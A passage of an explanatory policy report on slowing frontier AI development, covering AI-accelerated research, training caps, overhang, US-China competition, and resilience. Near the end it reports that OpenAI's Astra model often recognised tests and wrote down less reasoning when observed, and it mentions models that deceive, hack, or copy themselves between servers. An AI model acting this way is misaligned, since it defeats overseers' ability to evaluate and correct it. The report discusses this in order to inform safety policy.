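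When METR tested AI agents on the speedrun with up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 improved the record by only about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, The Decoder reports. The record was already highly optimised after two years of human effort, and newer models have since been released.

METR found a much larger effect inside Anthropic. Its investigation lasted 11 weeks and drew on confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models, according to stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser*. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration, which would make it responsible for nearly two-fifths of Anthropic's current pace. Estimates of the speed-up range from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D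 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also found that AI could not yet make major, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

Another plausible explanation is that large-scale reasoning training caused the acceleration and reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The cause matters for policy because an acceleration driven by AI systems doing research could continue as they improve, whereas a new training method might produce a single increase in speed.

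### Is pretraining accelerating too?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Lower loss means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

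OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. AI may also have begun to speed up the discovery of better training methods, and the paper says it made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform*, by a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research and compute all at once. The data fit that account well. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so part of the sudden improvement may be delayed progress. If so, the acceleration is evidence that compute still matters, and a cap might have prevented much of it.

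Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and argued that loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives some of Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
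|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI has proposed that developers agree not to train models below certain loss levels until they can better understand and monitor them. By these figures, such a limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. It would still account for better pretraining methods, which a FLOP cap does not.

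Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. A cap at that level, a tenth of the highest proposed, would have allowed most of them. Anthropic's recent progress is strong evidence that a high cap on individual training runs would do little to slow a leading developer in the short term, whatever caused the acceleration.

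### What does a six-week training delay achieve?

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a small real-world example of restricting one training run while other research continues. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic may extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

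The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with its own model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Such a short delay makes sense if pretraining is only one part of the work, because researchers can keep testing methods during the six weeks and start the eventual run with better ones. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly AI will take over research. The group wants a much longer slowdown.

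Limits on using AI for research have a larger effect in the same model. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That forecast generously assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

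A repeated wait can therefore delay progress more than a longer pause in a single training run, because it restricts the AI researchers that help build each new model. Such a wait is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. In its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic had at least told investors about a delay of more than a month.

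Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development. It could cover experiments and AI researchers as well as final training runs, so developers could not make up for a smaller run by using more compute to search for better methods.

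## How could such limits change who leads in AI and what happens later?

The long-run effects of a limit depend on its type and strictness. A cap on training would help weaker developers catch up with the leader, but chips would pile up while it lasted, so progress could jump when it ended. A freeze on building data centres would leave less room for such a jump, but it would protect companies that already have them. Cheaper models would probably still reach many of the same abilities eventually, so the value of either limit depends heavily on how people use the delay.

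### Would progress jump when a limit ended?

An "overhang" is progress that developers could make quickly if a limit did not forbid it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) describes two simple models of what happens after a limit ends. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year halt delays all later progress by two years. In the other, developers immediately catch up to where they would have been without the limit. The real outcome would probably fall between the two.

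Suppose AI normally improves by one equal step a year and dangerous AI is three steps away. Governments halt progress for two years, then lift the halt completely.

| Lost progress regained at the restart | Dangerous AI arrives | Time from restart to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 5 years | 3 years |
| Half | After 4 years | 2 years |
| All | After 3 years, as without a halt | 1 year |

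If progress catches up fully after the halt, the halt gains no time overall, and researchers get one year instead of three to study models better than today's. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects something like the middle row, in which powerful AI arrives later but the critical final stretch is shorter. AI Impacts considers time in that stretch the most valuable for safety, because researchers can then work on models close to the dangerous ones.

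The size of the jump when a limit ends depends on how much compute and how many unused methods have built up. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year under a two-year training cap, developers would have about seven times as much when the cap ended. Better methods would add less to the jump, because developers would already have used most of them in runs below the cap, except those that help only at large scale. A two-year halt on all training would also hold back two years of algorithmic progress. If methods improved threefold a year, this would multiply the jump by another nine, to about 60-fold.

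At the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar, 49% a year, a billion dollars would buy 3.3 times as much compute after a three-year pause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk* suggests it would buy 64 times as much, which is much too high. That estimate assumes three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last.

| Limit | What accumulates | What slows the catch-up |
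|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Working chips and data centres | Very little |
| Freeze on building | Plans, money and perhaps unused chips | About two years to build an American site |
| Cap on chip production | Money, chip designs and better methods | New factories, memory and packaging lines |
| Higher price of compute | Little, since no rule holds back a ready supply | No sudden change to catch up with |

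A training cap therefore leaves the most room for a jump when it ends, which is one reason MIRI's draft treaty would allow limits on chip production too. A building freeze could also end with a jump if companies had stockpiled chips, but few would buy expensive hardware they could not use.

There is little historical evidence for a full catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for a trend that stopped for outside reasons and then quickly recovered. The closest case was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 as war diverted industry, while engines kept improving. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but it never quite regained its old trend.

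The same essay suggests why such cases are rare. Temporary bans tend to last or give way to permanent rules. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines followed a year later. A ban also drives away investors and talented staff. Because AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips, chip progress would slow if they stopped buying.

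These reasons apply less to a training cap than to a broad halt, because under a cap companies could keep selling their existing models and use the revenue to buy chips. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining may have been a catch-up after a stall. No outside limit caused that stall, so the example is an imperfect precedent, but it makes a partial jump after a training cap ends seem quite plausible.

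AI Impacts recommends planning from the start for how a ceiling will end, for instance by raising it gradually. Another option is to replace it with safety audits of large training runs. Either would be safer than a fixed expiry date, though a court or a new government could still end the ceiling abruptly.

### Would a slower United States lose its lead?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that, contrary to the usual fear, China would be unlikely to keep its present pace and overtake the US if US AI slowed, because Chinese developers owe much of their pace to American ones. They train on American models' outputs, copy methods that have already worked, and buy specialised training data months later at a much lower price. The essay compares this to drafting, in which a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind the leader.

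Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by about seven months on average. (Its four-month figure, given earlier, is for open models since January 2026.) ChinaTalk also cites an estimate by IFP, a think tank, that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, counting rented chips. Based on past trends, this should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead in half.

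Those figures imply that the United States could give up some compute and keep most of its lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth just over three months. If American developers gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months of their 13-month lead. A lasting freeze would shrink the lead much more. If American compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as under the electricity freeze described earlier, while Chinese compute grew 2.6-fold, the whole compute advantage would disappear in about four and a half years. China's chip shortage makes such fast growth doubtful, but the longer a one-sided limit lasts, the more the United States would depend on export controls to stay ahead.

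Delaying releases might shrink the American lead even less. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy them. If American companies managed to block distillation, their lead would be larger to begin with, but an American slowdown would slow China less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data harvested through distillation by 90 to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. Coding skill is especially hard to protect, because customers can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs.

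ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down alone and keep a reduced lead. That seems reasonable for a modest or short slowdown. If AI takes over more of the research, the conclusion is less certain, because a small lead in automated research could grow quickly.

The US and Chinese governments both treated the September 2026 call for a slowdown as a matter of rivalry. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei, who made the call, had also insisted that China must not overtake and backed tighter chip controls, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

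A joint limit would largely avoid the problem. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the two countries pause frontier research together for a couple of years while people kept finding new uses for existing models. Semafor's *View* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. On a smaller scale, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

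### Which companies would gain?

A training cap reduces the advantage of the biggest companies. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer able to rent the 100 MW site from the earlier example for a month could match the largest permitted run, perhaps for less than $30 million. The leaders would still have better data, secret methods and more compute for experiments, but they could no longer stay ahead by training on a scale that nobody else could afford. This would be good for competition but might be bad for safety, because more companies would be close to the frontier and each would find it harder to slow down voluntarily.

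A building freeze has nearly the opposite effect, because newcomers have to rent from the companies that already own sites. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop that could widen the gap, in which better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models. Under a freeze, a company with spare capacity could keep this loop going for a while by buying better chips for its existing sites, but a company without sites could hardly start it.

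Who designs the limit also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that when Amodei called for the AI race to slow down, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepts that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

A company that slows down alone, however, gives its rivals time to win over its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. A legal limit on every developer would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing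 down, but Karpf's objection would still apply if the leading company wrote the law.

### Would cheap models catch up anyway?

Limits on the largest developers achieve less if everyone else soon reaches the same abilities. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will happen because each further increase in compute brings a smaller gain. It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better methods (2.8-fold a year). The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the leader's grows about 14-fold.

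They then apply a standard scaling law, in which C is effective compute in FLOP:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Both developers approach it, so the gap between them has to close eventually. With $1,000 buying 10^20 FLOP at the start, the formula gives these figures:

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
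| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |

By year 10 the leader is spending 340,000 times as much for less than half the advantage it had at the peak. With an older scaling law that has a much smaller exponent, the peak comes later, at about year 10. The leader's budget can't keep growing like this forever, because by year 20 it would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output.

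The gap closes faster for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for the best model available. In real-world data, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have moved much closer to the best ones on a broad knowledge test, but the gap seemed constant or growing when the researchers compared models by size.

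Prediction loss is a doubtful measure of what matters. In the figures Kaplan published, o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at about the same loss. The researchers who reported the result are also unsure that it holds for reinforcement learning.

The same group's follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on how ability is measured. It proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap lasts unless scores grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (assuming that growth is reasonably smooth). Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly. Going from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP raises log log C by only about 0.7.

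The same two models can look close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails each step with probability ε. It completes the whole task half the time when:

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

A cheap model that fails 1% of steps can manage a task of about 69 steps, and a leading model that fails 0.1% can manage about 690. If both become ten times as reliable, the gap between their success rates on a single step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the gap between their task lengths grows tenfold, because they can now manage about 690 and 6,900 steps.

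Some dangers have a ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Cheap models would eventually reach the same level, so limits on compute would only delay the spread. Other dangers have no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once, or how well an attack adapts to active defenders. For these, Fogelson and colleagues think controls on a rival's compute could preserve a lasting advantage. Both patterns appear in chess, where a budget smartphone already beats any human but engines can keep improving against each other.

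The theory describes the distant future, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. It also assumes that everyone benefits from better methods, so secrecy at the leading companies would slow the catch-up. If only the best model wins, even a tiny lead could keep its full value. The most useful conclusion for policy is that a limit can delay the first dangerous model, and probably the cheap copies that follow. Once that model exists, a cap on the largest runs can't keep the model's abilities scarce for long unless something also slows the spread of methods and chips.

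### Does acting early keep later choices open?

The option-value argument is that someone unsure whether AI needs restraint may still want governments to be able to impose it later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the July 2026 letter from AI company employees asked only for tools to set the pace, not for a slowdown now.

Barnett's *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability, sorted into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

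| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Operators learn to defeat monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new designs and greater use of run-time compute | Training spread across many sites; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive on its own | | |
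| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

Once a method is published, nobody can make it secret again. It is almost as hard to guarantee that a dangerous model has been deleted, even if its developer never released it. Training leaves many copies of the weights across different chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to another government. A few chips might be enough to run such a model, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites once it existed.

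The pathways also make each other worse. For example, hidden chips matter more as algorithms improve. There is no clear warning before it becomes too late to act, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training ends what a model will be able to do. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends acting early, with measures that fall well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, develop monitoring technology, watch for dangerous abilities and talk to rivals. They would also encourage small buyers to rent from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.

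The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt. Still, it is hard to dispute that some of these changes would be permanent. The claim that early action has few downsides is weaker. Steering small buyers towards a few cloud companies would give those companies more power. Export controls can keep chipmaking concentrated for now, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Governments that expected a future ban might stockpile chips in secret, a risk noted in the paper itself.

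A limit can also be hard to undo. If temporary bans tend to become permanent, as AI Impacts found likely, imposing one closes off choices too, so it makes sense to separate the preparations from the limit itself. A chip register would keep the option of a limit open at modest cost, whereas a training cap would already give up some of AI's benefits.

### Would resilience be a better use of effort?

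In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think many of the industry's critics put too much weight on slowing AI. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They would therefore build a broad set of defences centred on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

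One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarises research that divides adaptation measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, an electricity company could prepare to restart its grid after an AI-assisted attack, and officials could prepare to rerun an election if a fake video misled many voters.

Such measures need no agreement with China and still help after a dangerous ability has spread. They also avoid the harm a mistaken limit would do. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies.

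The case for resilience is weaker if AI improves very quickly or escapes human control. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. However, METR found that AI probably caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, though engineering work that a computer can check may explain much of that speedup. Institutions change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, so fast AI progress could outrun their reforms. Ordinary emergency plans would not be enough against a dangerous model that could copy itself from server to server. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the internet or using electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might fail.

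Resilience and prevention are compatible, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Resilience seems more useful against abilities that will spread anyway, while prevention matters more where the first dangerous model could do irreversible harm.

### What would the extra time be for?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He says the extra time could also be used for research into how models work inside, better testing, more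 careful operations and public debate.

Testing is perhaps the most urgent work to do during a slowdown. 80,000 Hours reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The outside testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a slowdown ended before researchers had tests that such a model couldn't recognise, regulators would face the same problem with a more capable model.

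The type of limit affects how much safety research is possible. A training cap leaves existing models and most research compute available for safety experiments. A limit on total electricity or chips would force companies to choose between safety research, other research and paying customers. Unless the law reserved some compute for safety, commercial pressure would probably determine how companies divided their compute.

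Governments would also need to use the time gained to prepare emergency services, fix vulnerable software and build the inspection tools that a longer limit would require. They could then raise a training ceiling in steps as developers passed agreed safety tests, so that developers could not start using all their accumulated compute at once. But nobody yet knows which test results would justify each step.
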